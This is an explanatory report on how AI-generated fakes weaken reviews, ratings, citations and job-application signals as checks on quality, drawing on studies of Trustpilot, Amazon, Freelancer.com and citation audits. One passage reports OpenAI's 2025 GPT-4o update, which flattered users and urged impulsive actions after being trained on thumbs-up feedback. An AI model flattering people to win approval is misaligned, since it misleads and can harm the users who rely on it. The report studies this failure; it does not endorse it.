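# Reviews, ratings and citations as oversight of AI when social proof is cheap to fake

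## What do ratings, citations and endorsements check, and what makes them hard to fake?

A reputation system collects judgements of past conduct and shows them to people or machines deciding whom to trust. The auction site eBay runs one of the oldest online, in which buyer and seller can rate each other after a sale and the totals appear next to their names. Reviews on Amazon or Yelp work similarly. Citations serve a similar purpose in research, though less directly, since a reference usually records that a later researcher found the earlier work worth using. Software developers also star, download and recommend one another's code. People use all of these to judge something they cannot inspect, by looking at what happened to others who tried it.

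Ratings, citations and endorsements persuade people partly through social proof, which is evidence that others have chosen, liked or endorsed something, used as a reason to do the same. Following others makes sense when they know something, but less so when they are copying too, because the agreement of a large crowd can then rest on what a few early people knew. Social proof also depends on the others being separate people. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent ones to outvote or outrate the rest. A system's exposure depends largely on how easily anyone can create new identities in it.

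With generative AI, anyone can now produce fluent, varied praise at almost no cost. A growing share of its readers are also AI agents, meaning AI systems that act on someone's behalf, for example by buying or running software.

### In what sense this is oversight

Oversight here means people's ability to notice bad conduct or poor quality and penalise it, so a crowd of customers can exercise it without anyone being in charge. One diner notices a bad kitchen and posts a review, and later diners eat elsewhere. The prospect of this gives sellers a reason to behave well even towards buyers they will never meet again. Reviews also help honest sellers stay in business. When buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad, they will pay only a middling price, and the better sellers leave, which the economist George Akerlof described as a "market for lemons".

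Treating reviews as oversight is an interpretation, and few reviewers would describe themselves as overseers, but there is some evidence for it. *Consumer Reviews and Regulation* (2024) matches Yelp reviews of New York restaurants with the city's health inspections from 2010 to 2016, and tests how well a statistical model predicts particular violations with and without the reviews. The model's score is the chance that it ranks an inspection with a given violation above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Using only the letter grade on the restaurant's door, the model scored below 0.55 for all but one violation. Yelp data added 0.13 for hot food kept too cool, 0.10 for contaminated food and 0.08 for live cockroaches, but little for violations involving things like pesticides or construction materials. The predictive words included "roach" and "nauseous". Even with the reviews,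 no score exceeded 0.68.

Diners punished restaurants modestly for poor hygiene. In the two weeks after reviews with especially bad signs of it, a restaurant's chance of selling out on the booking site OpenTable fell by 0.6 percentage points, or 2.9% of its usual level. Restaurants that were more visible on Yelp also committed fewer violations that diners can notice. The OpenTable data cover fewer than one in twenty of the restaurants that the city inspected, mostly in Manhattan, so the sales result may not hold for a takeaway in Queens.

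Ratings mostly measure satisfaction rather than safety, and they have little direct power to prevent harm. A diner can't see whether the cook washes their hands and can't close the kitchen, and someone has to eat the bad meal before anyone can write about it. Reviews also rarely mention safety. Culotta, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Reviews on Airbnb*, searched 4.8 million guest reviews from five American cities and found that 0.51% raised a safety concern. But a listing's occupancy fell by 2.41% after a safety complaint about the property itself and by 1.45% after one about the neighbourhood, and nightly prices fell by about 1.5% in both cases.

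The Airbnb research also shows that reviews are a weaker check because the platform decides what to publish. In a simulation by Culotta and colleagues, deleting all neighbourhood complaints raised the value of Airbnb's bookings by about 0.3% and lowered guests' welfare by 1.2% if guests did not become warier in response. If they did, Airbnb's gain disappeared. Making every guest as alert as those who had written such complaints raised guests' welfare by roughly 10% and cut bookings by between 2.7% and 6%. Airbnb therefore has a small incentive to hide these complaints and a larger one to avoid making all guests aware of the problems they describe.

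Ratings are no substitute for inspections, but official checks have flaws too. New York's restaurant inspection scores bunch suspiciously at 13 points, the worst score that still earns an A, and which inspector visited explained more of the variation in scores than the restaurant's observable characteristics did. Ratings are frequent and cost little to collect but miss much of what matters, while inspections are rare but cover far more. Ratings seem to provide oversight of what users can experience for themselves, and very little beyond that.

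### Flaws older than generative AI

Scores were already skewed towards the top before AI, so they are a flawed baseline for measuring the damage it does. On eBay, traders often negotiated before leaving bad feedback, and some kept quiet because they feared retaliation. Moderate discontent therefore went unrecorded, and buyers learned rather little from a near-perfect record.

Self-selection is a related problem, because reviewers are not a random sample of buyers. Some dissatisfied customers leave, and the system loses their future ratings. Culotta and colleagues found that guests who had written about an unsafe neighbourhood were 60% less likely than similar guests to book on Airbnb again.

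Some sellers also committed plain fraud by rating one another in rings and paying for praise, and a trader with a ruined reputation could often register under a new name. By 2014, economists were publishing on fake reviews, and Yelp was already hiding reviews it judged fake and leaving them out of a restaurant's average. These systems still worked tolerably well, partly because faking at scale took human labour, a barrier that language models have weakened.

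### Four ways deployed AI relies on these records

When a user asks an AI assistant that searches the web for a good dishwasher or a reliable paper, the assistant often draws on reviews, rankings and citations. The user then sees a single confident answer and may never look at the sources behind it.

People also choose AI tools by popularity. Few of them can test a model or software add-on properly, so they go by download counts, stars on code-sharing sites, and leaderboards built from users' votes.

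AI agents also need some basis for choosing whom to deal with, as when a shopping agent picks a seller or a coding agent picks a package to install. Developers have begun to build public ratings of agents themselves, for other agents to consult. An agent can now make a payment or run code without any person looking at the record first.

Finally, developers use ratings in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one failure, an update of 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. In the relevant stage of training, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The resulting model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment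 was that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept such behaviour in check.

OpenAI launched the model because the small group of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it, even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Three days later, the company began a full rollback. Nobody had to fake a rating for this to happen. It is the strongest case available for the view that ratings capture satisfaction and miss safety. However, user feedback was also among the things that OpenAI monitored in the two days before the rollback, so it may have helped to expose the problem as well as cause it.

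### When a signal is worth believing

Economists have a standard account of when a stranger's signal deserves belief, which goes back to Michael Spence's work of 1973 on job markets. Suppose that being taken for a good worker is worth *b*, and that sending some signal, such as a degree or a careful application, costs a good worker *c*<sub>good</sub> and a bad one *c*<sub>bad</sub>. The signal separates the two when

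*c*<sub>good</sub> < *b* < *c*<sub>bad</sub>.

A signal can distinguish good workers from bad ones even if it isn't useful in itself. It works because bad workers would lose more by faking it than they would gain, so only good workers find it worth sending.

Reviews fit this account if we consider the burden on a forger rather than on an honest reviewer. Honest reviews take little effort to write, and the seller of a good product gets them for free. A forger needs an account that looks real, a plausible text and perhaps a purchase, and also risks a penalty. Language models have made the text almost effortless to produce. Whether reviews remain a useful signal depends on how much of the forger's burden came from writing the text, and on how much the forger stands to gain.

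Two recent theoretical papers model what happens when AI takes over the work that made a signal hard to fake. In *Performance Manipulation* (2026), people divide their effort between creative work, which rewards ability more, and mechanical work, which AI makes easy for everyone. With modest AI, able people still stand out. With sufficiently advanced AI, mechanical work is so rewarding that everyone chooses it, the effort needed for a good performance no longer depends on ability, and observers cannot tell who is able. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) models workers who buy AI output and submit it as their own. When that output is cheap, the least able buy their whole signal without working, while the most able work harder than before. Cheap AI output can therefore waste honest people's effort as well as mislead those who judge them.

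### Cover letters before and after language models

The best measurement of such a breakdown comes from job applications, where nearly all the effort of sending the signal went into writing. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses internal data from Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off tasks and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The paper covers about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers, and divides the jobs into those posted before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022.

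Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a language model, scored each proposal on nine criteria, such as whether the worker seemed to have read the job post and understood the goal. Criteria about tailoring counted double, and a proposal lost all its tailoring points if it was nearly a copy of another by the same worker. Total scores could range from 0 to 18. The measure of effort was the time between opening the post and applying, taken from click records, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

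Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as a price cut of about $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Workers who took longer wrote better-tailored proposals, even when Galdin and Silbert compared applications from the same worker. Effort also predicted whether the worker would finish the job with a five-star rating.

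In the last four months of the data, from late March 2024, the same improvement in a proposal was worth only about $15. Freelancer.com had by then introduced its own AI writing tool, and proposals written with it averaged 11.9 on the scale, compared with 5.2 for proposals written before ChatGPT. Among these AI-written proposals, the ones that took longer scored lower. Better proposals no longer predicted five-star completion, and although the time a worker spent on the proposal still did, employers cannot see it.

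A five-star rating is itself a reputation signal with all the flaws described above, so Galdin and Silbert are partly testing one such signal against another. The $15 figure also suggests that employers went on paying something for a quality that was no longer very informative. The most quoted results come from a simulation of the earlier market with written proposals removed altogether. In that simulation, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These results therefore describe the effect of losing the signal completely rather than observed hiring.

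In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied 5.8 million applications on the same site from the months around April 2023, when the site introduced the writing tool. The link between tailored letters and callbacks weakened by 52%. It weakened by 36% even for letters written without the site's tool. Some of those may have come from ChatGPT, but others presumably came from people who did the work themselves and got less credit for it. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose link with callbacks grew by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion over these few months.

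Other studies found similar but smaller or less direct effects. Columbia Business School reports experiments by Bo Cowgill and colleagues in which generative AI made evaluators 4–9% worse at distinguishing skilled candidates from less-qualified ones. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved weaker applicants' letters the most, but mainly in standardised passages that mattered little, and the applicants got no more interviews.

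Cui and colleagues observed that once text became easy to produce, employers relied more on workers' records. This favours established workers over newcomers. It is unclear whether the records are good enough evidence of ability to justify that reliance. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything an employer could observe about a worker apart from the proposal and the price, including reputation, accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ability. Relying more on ratings also increases the gain from faking them. In Spence's terms, this raises *b* just as buyers start to depend on *b* staying below the forger's costs.

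People who judge others' work can also look for new signals. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed software developers who vet proposed changes to shared code. Their most common reason for putting off a proposal was a vague or generic AI-generated description (64.9%). They most valued a professional response to their first comments (82.4%) and evidence of testing (81.2%), both of which are hard to produce without understanding the change. The paper presents its signalling interpretation as an after-the-fact explanation to be tested by experiments. Such responses and test evidence also become easy to produce once an AI agent can run the tests and answer the comments.

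### How much a positive review is worth

Fake praise makes a positive review weaker evidence that a product is good. Suppose honest reviewers praise a good product 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. A positive review from one of them is three times as likely if the product is good, so a reader should multiply the odds that it is good by three, the likelihood ratio. A reader who starts at even odds ends at three to one, or 75%.

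Suppose a share *f* of all reviews is fake praise. A good product's reviews are then positive with probability *f* + 0.9(1 − *f*), and a bad product's with probability *f* + 0.3(1 − *f*).

| Share of fake praise | Positive reviews, good product | Positive reviews, bad product | Likelihood ratio | Chance the product is good after one positive review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% |
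| Half | 95% | 65% | 1.46 | 59% |
| Nine in ten | 99% | 93% | 1.06 | 52% |

When half the reviews are fake, it takes about three positive ones to provide as much evidence as one used to. When nine in ten are fake, it takes about eighteen. The greater danger is to a reader who hasn't noticed the fakes. If reviews were as reliable as before, five positive ones would justify odds of 243 to 1 that the product is good, but when 90% are fake, the right odds are about 1.4 to 1.

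Negative reviews remain more informative than the average score when attackers add fake praise. Honest reviewers pan a good product 10% of the time and a bad one 70% of the time, a ratio of 1/7. Fake praise reduces both shares by the same proportion, so the ratio stays at 1/7 until attackers also fake complaints, and a shopper can still learn something from the complaints. The average score becomes much less useful to a shopper or a piece of software, because the gap between the two products' shares of positive reviews has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 6.

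These results assume that good and bad products attract the same share of fake reviews, and they change if that is wrong. If good products attract more fakes, a positive review can become more informative than it was. If only bad products attract them, and nine in ten of a bad product's reviews are bought, then 93% of its reviews are positive, against 90% for a good product, and praise becomes very slight evidence against a product. A complaint becomes mild evidence in a product's favour, because complaints make up 10% of a good product's reviews and only 7% of a bad one's, a ratio of 1.43.

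## Have AI-written reviews changed what review sites show?

How much a shopper should trust a good review depends on the share of reviews that are fake. Nobody knows that share for any large site, mainly because neither people nor software can reliably identify fakes from their wording.

### Spotting an AI-written review

Readers were bad at spotting machine-written reviews well before ChatGPT. In *Stay On-Topic* (2018), experienced readers had to pick out the four machine-written reviews in each set of 30 short restaurant reviews. They found 61% of the fakes written by an older type of language model, but only 20% of those written by a newer type built for translation. Picking at random would have found about 13%.

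In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with a modern model. They took 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had OpenAI's o1 write 25 more. After studying how real customers write, they told the model to vary the length, occasionally use capitals for emphasis, and make about five mistakes in every ten reviews. The 288 people who judged all 50 reviews were right 50.8% of the time, about what they would have got by guessing. Seven language models did no better and classified most of the reviews as real. The human judges were suspicious of praise and especially likely to mistake fake complaints for real ones. This is worrying because complaints stay informative only as long as attackers don't fake them too.

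That test was small, with only fifty reviews from one product category. Specially trained software does far better, at least on text like its training data. In *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026) had six language models write nearly 79,000 reviews from summaries of real Google Maps reviews, all posted before 2018. They then trained a detector on these and on human reviews. They measured its performance by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are AI-written with the share of AI-written texts that the detector catches. The detector scored 99.98% on reviews held back from the same collection, but 41% on film reviews from another collection, 36% on news articles and 30% on Reddit posts.

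The detector still scored above 99% on reviews written by three models it had not been trained on, including reviews of health apps, but Schäfer and colleagues had used the same prompts to generate them. They suspect that the detector may partly have learned to recognise traces of those prompts. People who sell fake reviews will write their own prompts, so the near-perfect score is a poor guide to performance on a real site. Real reviews are also very short. The detector was trained on texts of roughly 100 to 300 words and did only slightly worse on texts of 20 to 100, but the Amazon reviews that Meng and colleagues sampled averaged 30 words, and a tenth had fewer than four.

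### Why platforms watch accounts more than text

Even a perfect detector of AI text would not reliably identify fake reviews. Which?, a British consumer organisation, defines a fake review as one whose writer has had no genuine first-hand experience of the product or service. By that definition, an honest customer who asks ChatGPT to tidy up a complaint has not written a fake review. ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*, from December 2024, mentions non-native speakers who use AI to correct their English. Amazon and Trustpilot, a site where customers review companies, told reporters that they allow such help if the experience is real, while Yelp wants reviewers to write in their own words.

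People also write many fake reviews by hand. Osborne (2026), in *Five Stars Only*, describes a black market that operates openly on Facebook and elsewhere, where sellers offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews. The wording of such a review may not reveal that it is fake.

Platforms can see things that readers can't, such as when an account was opened, what else it has reviewed and which other accounts act at the same time. Amazon has said that outside researchers fall short because they lack this information. Which?'s *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews* gives an example of how useful it is. One business had a score of 4.9 on Trustpilot from 974 reviews, but 91% of its five-star ratings came from people who had never reviewed any other business. According to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026), more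 than 23 million people posted their first Trustpilot review in 2025, about a third of that year's submissions and far below 91%. Someone reading the business's reviews one at a time would have been unlikely to notice the pattern. Trustpilot had already put a warning on the business for misleading behaviour but had left its score in place.

Account histories can be faked as well, and AI makes that easier. The head of Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, told ABC News that many AI-written reviews on Yelp seemed to come from people trying to post enough to earn the site's "Elite" badge. The badge is meant to mark trustworthy reviewers, and fraudsters want it because it makes their profiles look real. Before language models, writing a history of fifty plausible restaurant reviews took days. Fraudsters still need things that a model can't supply by itself, such as accounts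 that aren't obviously linked.

### How many reviews are fake?

Most published estimates come from companies that sell detection or run review sites, and they measure different things. Spero (2025), in *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, ran Pangram's detector over 30,000 reviews of 500 best-selling products. The detector flagged 909 (3%) as AI-generated with high confidence. Of the flagged reviews, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the rest, and 93% carried Amazon's "Verified Purchase" badge.

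Pangram benefits if people worry about AI-written reviews, and Spero reports no error rate for texts this short. The sample also covers only the reviews that Amazon shows first. Spero had earlier told reporters that AI-written reviews sometimes rise to the top because they are detailed and seem well thought out. If so, they would be rarer among Amazon's reviews as a whole. The 3% also measures AI writing rather than fraud. Many of those 909 reviewers may have bought the product, liked it and wanted help with the wording.

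The Transparency Company, which also makes detection software and describes itself as a watchdog, analysed 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services for a report that ABC News covered. It judged nearly 14% of them likely to be fake, and was highly confident that 2.3 million, or about 3%, were partly or wholly AI-written. Taken at face value, these figures mean that AI was not the main source of fakes in 2024, because even if every AI-written review was fake, they would make up less than a quarter of the suspected fakes. The company may have missed a lot of AI text, for the reasons already given.

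The British government estimated in 2023 that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping sites is probably fake, and that most of these are positive. The estimate, which Meng and colleagues cite, includes fakes written by both people and machines.

Trustpilot removed 7.8 million reviews as fake in 2025, up from 4.5 million in 2024, NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026) reports. The figures are in the company's latest yearly count, from November 2026. The removed reviews were 11% of the 70 million submitted in 2025. SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report* gives a total of 61 million reviews for 2024, which puts that year's share at about 7%. In the years before that, the share stayed near 6%.

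Trustpilot says bad actors are using AI to scale up their deception, which would explain the rise in removals, but so would better detection. Software made 91% of the removals in 2025, and in 2024 automatic removals had already grown by 53%, according to TechInformed's *Trustpilot tackles review bombing with AI*. The count of removals includes any honest reviews that the software deleted by mistake and leaves out every fake it missed, so it doesn't show whether the share of fakes left on the site rose or fell. Trustpilot also has a reason to look vigilant. In March 2026 Italy's competition authority fined it €4 million after findings about how authentic and representative its reviews were. The company disputes the findings and plans to appeal.

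*Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days* (Rijo, 2026) reports on an outside study of 2.7 million reviews, nearly 2% of which disappeared within a week. Outsiders can't see what Google blocks before publication, and they can't easily tell whether Google removed a review or its writer deleted it. So although 2% is lower than Trustpilot's 11%, it doesn't show that a smaller share of Google Maps reviews are fake. Amazon, Yelp and Google say they have blocked or removed huge numbers of suspect reviews, but their totals, like Trustpilot's, leave out any fakes they didn't recognise.

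People also often repeat that 30% of online reviews are fake. This isn't a measurement, because the figure usually comes without a site, a date, a definition of "fake" or a method of telling. Even with all of those, a detector's output needs correcting for its mistakes. If a share *p* of reviews is fake, and the software catches a share *s* of the fakes and wrongly flags a share *e* of the honest reviews, then it will flag

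*sp* + *e*(1 − *p*)

of all reviews. Suppose it flags 14%. If it catches 70% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of honest reviews, the true share of fakes is about 7%. If it catches only 40% but wrongly flags just 1%, the true share is 33%. Both pairs of error rates are invented, but neither is absurd, and without knowing the real ones nobody can choose between 7% and 33%.

### Trustpilot ratings after OpenAI's releases

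Researchers can look for changes in ratings when AI suddenly improves, instead of trying to identify which reviews AI wrote. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) did this in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, using 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews of about 137,000 companies, posted in 2023 and 2024.

They listed ten dates on which OpenAI cut the price of its models for developers, released a new one, or both. Outsiders rarely know such dates more than a day or two ahead, and OpenAI does not choose them with Trustpilot in mind. For each date, they compared reviews from the seven days before with reviews from the seven days after, excluding the day itself. The comparison covered 2.8 million reviews in total.

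A simple before-and-after comparison would pick up anything else that happened in the same fortnight. Lerman and colleagues therefore used Trustpilot's verified reviews as a control group. These are reviews that Trustpilot has linked to a confirmed purchase or experience, and they make up about 60% of the total. Faking them in bulk is harder, so AI should affect them less. If *U* is the average rating in unverified reviews and *V* the average in verified ones, the estimated effect is

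(*U*<sub>after</sub> − *U*<sub>before</sub>) − (*V*<sub>after</sub> − *V*<sub>before</sub>).

Economists call this a difference-in-differences. The actual calculation also compares each company only with itself and adjusts for the calendar week.

Verified ratings hardly moved. Unverified ratings fell by 0.017 stars relative to them, with 0.34 percentage points more one-star reviews and 0.46 points fewer five-star reviews. In the week before the dates, the gap between the two groups had shown no sign of widening or narrowing, which supports the comparison. The fall was greatest between three and five days after the date and then faded. New models accounted for nearly all of it:

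| Type of event | Number of dates | Change in average rating | Change in one-star share | Change in five-star share | Distinguishable from no change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | −0.017 stars | +0.34 points | −0.46 points | Yes |
| New model only | 4 | −0.032 stars | +0.70 points | −0.86 points | Yes |
| Price cut only | 4 | −0.005 stars | −0.02 points | −0.16 points | No |
| Both at once | 2 | −0.011 stars | +0.20 points | −0.34 points | No |

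These effects are small. The sample contains roughly 560,000 unverified reviews from the ten weeks after the dates, and 0.34% of that is about 1,900 extra one-star reviews, or 190 a week across the whole site. This conversion is rough because the calculation gives a company's quiet days as much weight as its busy ones. A drop of 0.017 stars would seldom change a score that Trustpilot shows to one decimal place.

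The ordinary gap between verified and unverified reviews is about sixty times larger. Before the dates, unverified reviews rated the same companies 1.04 stars lower than verified ones, and the share giving one star was 26 percentage points higher. Lerman and colleagues suggest that companies may encourage satisfied customers to leave verified reviews, while angry customers may prefer to stay anonymous, so this gap shouldn't be read as a measure of fraud. Anyone comparing two companies on Trustpilot should probably worry more about which customers each company encourages to leave reviews than about the effect of a new language model.

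### A lower bound, and on what?

Lerman and colleagues call their result a lower bound on AI activity, for two reasons. Their method detects only the extra activity that follows a release, so it would miss a company that posted ten AI-written reviews every week throughout. They could also analyse only the reviews that remained after Trustpilot's filtering, so their data exclude any fakes that Trustpilot caught. Both points are right, but the result is a lower bound only if AI-written reviews caused the fall.

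They also suspect that companies are using AI mainly to attack rivals. Fake praise casts suspicion on the company it praises, whereas a fake complaint could have come from anyone, and earlier research suggests that complaints influence customers more than praise does. A convincing complaint also needs specific details, which better models are better at inventing. Ratings fell most among the companies with the fewest reviews and those with the most, although the evidence for the smallest companies is weak. Rivals may target these two groups because a few bad reviews can ruin the score of a company with only sixty, and a very large company has many customers to win.

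Other evidence suggests that fake reviews tend to be positive. The AI-written reviews that Pangram found on Amazon were more positive than the human ones, and the British government thought that most fakes were positive. This is compatible with what Lerman and colleagues found, because Pangram measured a level on Amazon, while Lerman and colleagues measured a change on Trustpilot. Trustpilot may also be better at removing fake praise than fake complaints, a possibility that Lerman and colleagues accept.

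Genuine customers could also explain the pattern, because a better model may make it easier for them to put their complaints into words. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two of the four models in the "new model only" group, were released to the public in ChatGPT as well as to developers. The verified reviews don't rule this explanation out. If angry customers tend to post unverified reviews, a tool that helps them write will lower unverified ratings and leave verified ones unchanged, as fake reviews would.

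Some of the findings don't help decide between the two explanations. Price cuts made no difference, but this is weak evidence that the writers were ordinary people, who don't pay developer prices. At the early-2023 price of $0.002 per thousand tokens (a token is a short word or part of one), a typical Trustpilot review of 33 words cost around a hundredth of a cent to generate, so a professional faker would hardly have noticed a discount. Lerman and colleagues also found no robust rise in the number of reviews, their length or their similarity to one another. This is only weak evidence against AI use, honest or not, because the effect is too small for these checks to detect reliably. If the extra 0.34% of reviews had each run to 100 words more than usual, the average length would have risen by about a third of a word. The estimated rise was 0.2 words, with a standard error of the same size.

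Bursts of reviews are more promising evidence. After new models came out, a company became slightly more likely to receive between 20 and 99 unverified reviews in a single day. An OpenAI release gives honest customers no reason to complain about the same company on the same day, but someone running a campaign might well post in batches.

This result depends heavily on the release of 18 December 2024. In separate estimates for the four releases, the chance of such a day rose by 0.032 percentage points after that release and by 0.013 points after the May 2024 release, and it barely changed or fell slightly after the other two. December's was also the only release before which the two kinds of review had been moving in step. But the week after 18 December ends on Christmas Day, when a delivery company or toy shop that has let people down can expect many angry reviews at once, most of them probably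 unverified. OpenAI's release that day was also a version of GPT-4o mini for live conversation, an unlikely tool for writing reviews. The fall in ratings is less open to this objection because it appeared after all four releases and was about as large in May and September as in December.

Lerman and colleagues consider a change in Trustpilot's filtering the main rival explanation. If Trustpilot adjusted its software whenever a new model appeared, the mix of surviving reviews could shift without any change in what people submitted. They think this is unlikely, because a general adjustment would have affected companies of all sizes, but they can't rule it out.

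There is fairly good evidence that unverified ratings dipped after new models came out. Fake reviews are a plausible cause, but the idea that rivals ordered them is mostly conjecture, since the data don't identify who wrote a review or why. Trustpilot could probably settle the question from its own records, because it knows which reviews it deleted in those weeks, whether the new one-star reviewers had posted reviews before, and whether the same accounts praised a competitor.

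### Do readers still trust reviews?

Stated trust is high, at least among people who already use reviews. In April 2026 the polling company FocalData surveyed 504 British consumers who relied on reviews when shopping, on behalf of Trustpilot. Of those who used AI to research purchases, 88% said they would trust an AI-generated summary based on independent review sites, according to Business Quarter. Among 1,001 people in Germany and Italy the figure was 84%. The sample left out anyone who had given up on reviews, and Trustpilot would like to supply the kind of summary the question asked about. A single survey also can't show whether trust is rising or falling.

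NewsIreland.EU cites the Irish media regulator's finding that 71% of people in Ireland are concerned about what is real and fake online, up from 68% a year earlier, and that only 14% trust news from AI chatbots. These findings are not specific to reviews, and people may well distrust a chatbot's news but still believe online reviews.

People don't seem to have abandoned reviews. Trustpilot's yearly total of reviews rose from 61 million to 70 million, although if both figures include reviews it later removed, additional fakes account for more than a third of the increase. Osborne reports that reviews strongly influence the decisions of about 70% of consumers.

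Stable trust among readers does not show that reviews are still sound, because trust would also hold up if the fakes were convincing. People in the experiment by Meng and colleagues could not tell real reviews from fake ones, so readers in general would probably not notice or lose trust if the share of fakes doubled.

More people now also learn about reviews through AI assistants' answers. In a March 2026 study for Trustpilot, the marketing agency Seer Interactive examined 804,491 AI-generated answers about 1,926 brands and found that they cited Trustpilot at least twice as often as any other review site. Fake reviews that get past Trustpilot's filters can therefore also influence people who never visit the site.

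## Do citations and peer review still signal sound research?

Researchers judge much of what they read by other people's opinions of it, as recorded in citations and referees' reports. According to *From existence checking to semantic auditing*, a citation credits the author of an idea and lets readers verify a claim. A referee is an expert, usually unpaid, who reads a manuscript for a journal or conference and advises whether to publish it. A referee's report should mean that someone competent has read the paper closely and looked for mistakes.

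Readers rely on citations and peer review because they can't repeat every experiment. Funders and hiring committees often go by citation counts and lists of peer-reviewed papers, sometimes for work that none of them could assess. AI assistants that look up papers draw on the same literature. But many researchers don't check references carefully. In a survey of 97 researchers reported in *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 76.7% of those who review papers did not inspect references thoroughly, and 41.5% of authors admitted pasting in ready-made references without checking them.

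### Invented references

A language model asked for sources can cite a paper that doesn't exist, combining a plausible title with well-known names and a real journal. When Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for computer science references, the share of invented references ranged from 14% to 95%.

The largest count of fabricated references in the literature is *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and three preprint sites, where researchers post work before peer review. Software looked up each title in two large academic databases, discarded references to things like news articles, and searched Google Scholar for the rest. Some genuine references always fail such a search, for example because of a formatting error, so Zhao and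 colleagues treated the failure rate before ChatGPT as the normal level of error and counted only failures above that rate.

By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, which mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science, and 0.21% on the biology site bioRxiv. It was 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science and law. If the trend continued to December, these four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Most affected papers contained only a few, scattered among genuine ones. This looks more like authors accepting a model's suggestions without checking them than wholesale fabrication.

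Other researchers have counted affected papers instead of references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 at three language-processing conferences over two years, half of them at the most recent, EMNLP 2025. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gives the yearly rates. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) covers a biomedical audit in *The Lancet* led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University.

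| Papers checked | Earlier share with an invented reference | Latest share |
|---|---|---|
| Eight AI and security venues (Xu and colleagues) | 0.89% (2020–2024 average) | 1.61% (2025) |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP (Sakai and colleagues) | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% (2025) |
| Biomedical papers in PubMed (Retraction Watch) | 0.04% (2023) | 0.36% (first seven weeks of 2026) |

All three rates in the table rose, though their levels aren't comparable because Xu and colleagues counted any reference they couldn't trace, including human errors.

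The two biomedical studies seem to disagree. Topaz's team found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or about 0.004%, while Zhao and colleagues estimated a rate more than sixty times higher for PubMed Central. Much of the gap probably comes from what each team could check. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) notes that the *Lancet* audit verified only references with a DOI or PubMed number, the standard identifiers for papers, and an invented paper may well have neither. The audit also averaged over three years as the problem grew. Its count is best treated as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high if ordinary referencing errors also increased after 2022.

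Even at the higher rates, nearly all references exist. An invented one is a useful warning about the rest of the paper, since whoever cited it can't have read it and may not have read the others. The volunteer moderators who screen arXiv submissions don't systematically check references, yet invented references were 4.5 times as common in the manuscripts they rejected as in those they accepted. They still let through an estimated 78.8% of the invented references submitted.

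Peer review often misses invented references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing untraceable references with their published journal versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. At NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, three to five referees read each paper. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that GPTZero, which sells AI detection, later found 100 invented references in 53 of the 4,841 accepted papers it scanned.

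### Bought and self-made citations

An invented reference rarely benefits the author who includes it, but citation mills sell citations to scientists who want a higher count. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), Ibrahim, Liu, Zaki and Rahwan examined about 1.6 million profiles on Google Scholar, which displays a citation total for each scientist. Their survey of faculty at highly ranked universities confirmed that people widely use these profiles to evaluate scientists. The researchers also bought 50 citations from a citation-boosting service in the name of a scientist who didn't exist. The purchase proves that citations are for sale, but it is little evidence of how many real scientists buy them.

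A scientist can also manufacture citations by posting papers that cite one another. A common summary of a career is the h-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* of the scientist's papers have at least *h* citations each. If *n* papers all cite one another, each has *n* − 1 citations, so together they have

*n*(*n* − 1)

citations and an h-index of *n* − 1. Twenty such papers produce 380 citations and an h-index of 19. Even if each paper cites only the earlier ones, the author ends up with 190 citations and an h-index of 10. The work grows in proportion to the number of papers, while the citations grow roughly with its square. Writing twenty passable papers used to take years, and a language model can now draft them in a day.

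Anyone who checks where the citations come from can easily spot rings like this, much as Trustpilot can see when a company's positive reviewers have never reviewed anything else. A hiring committee that looks only at the total won't notice. Databases that index only selected journals are harder to fill with self-published papers than Google Scholar, which gathers papers from across the web.

### Referee reports written by AI

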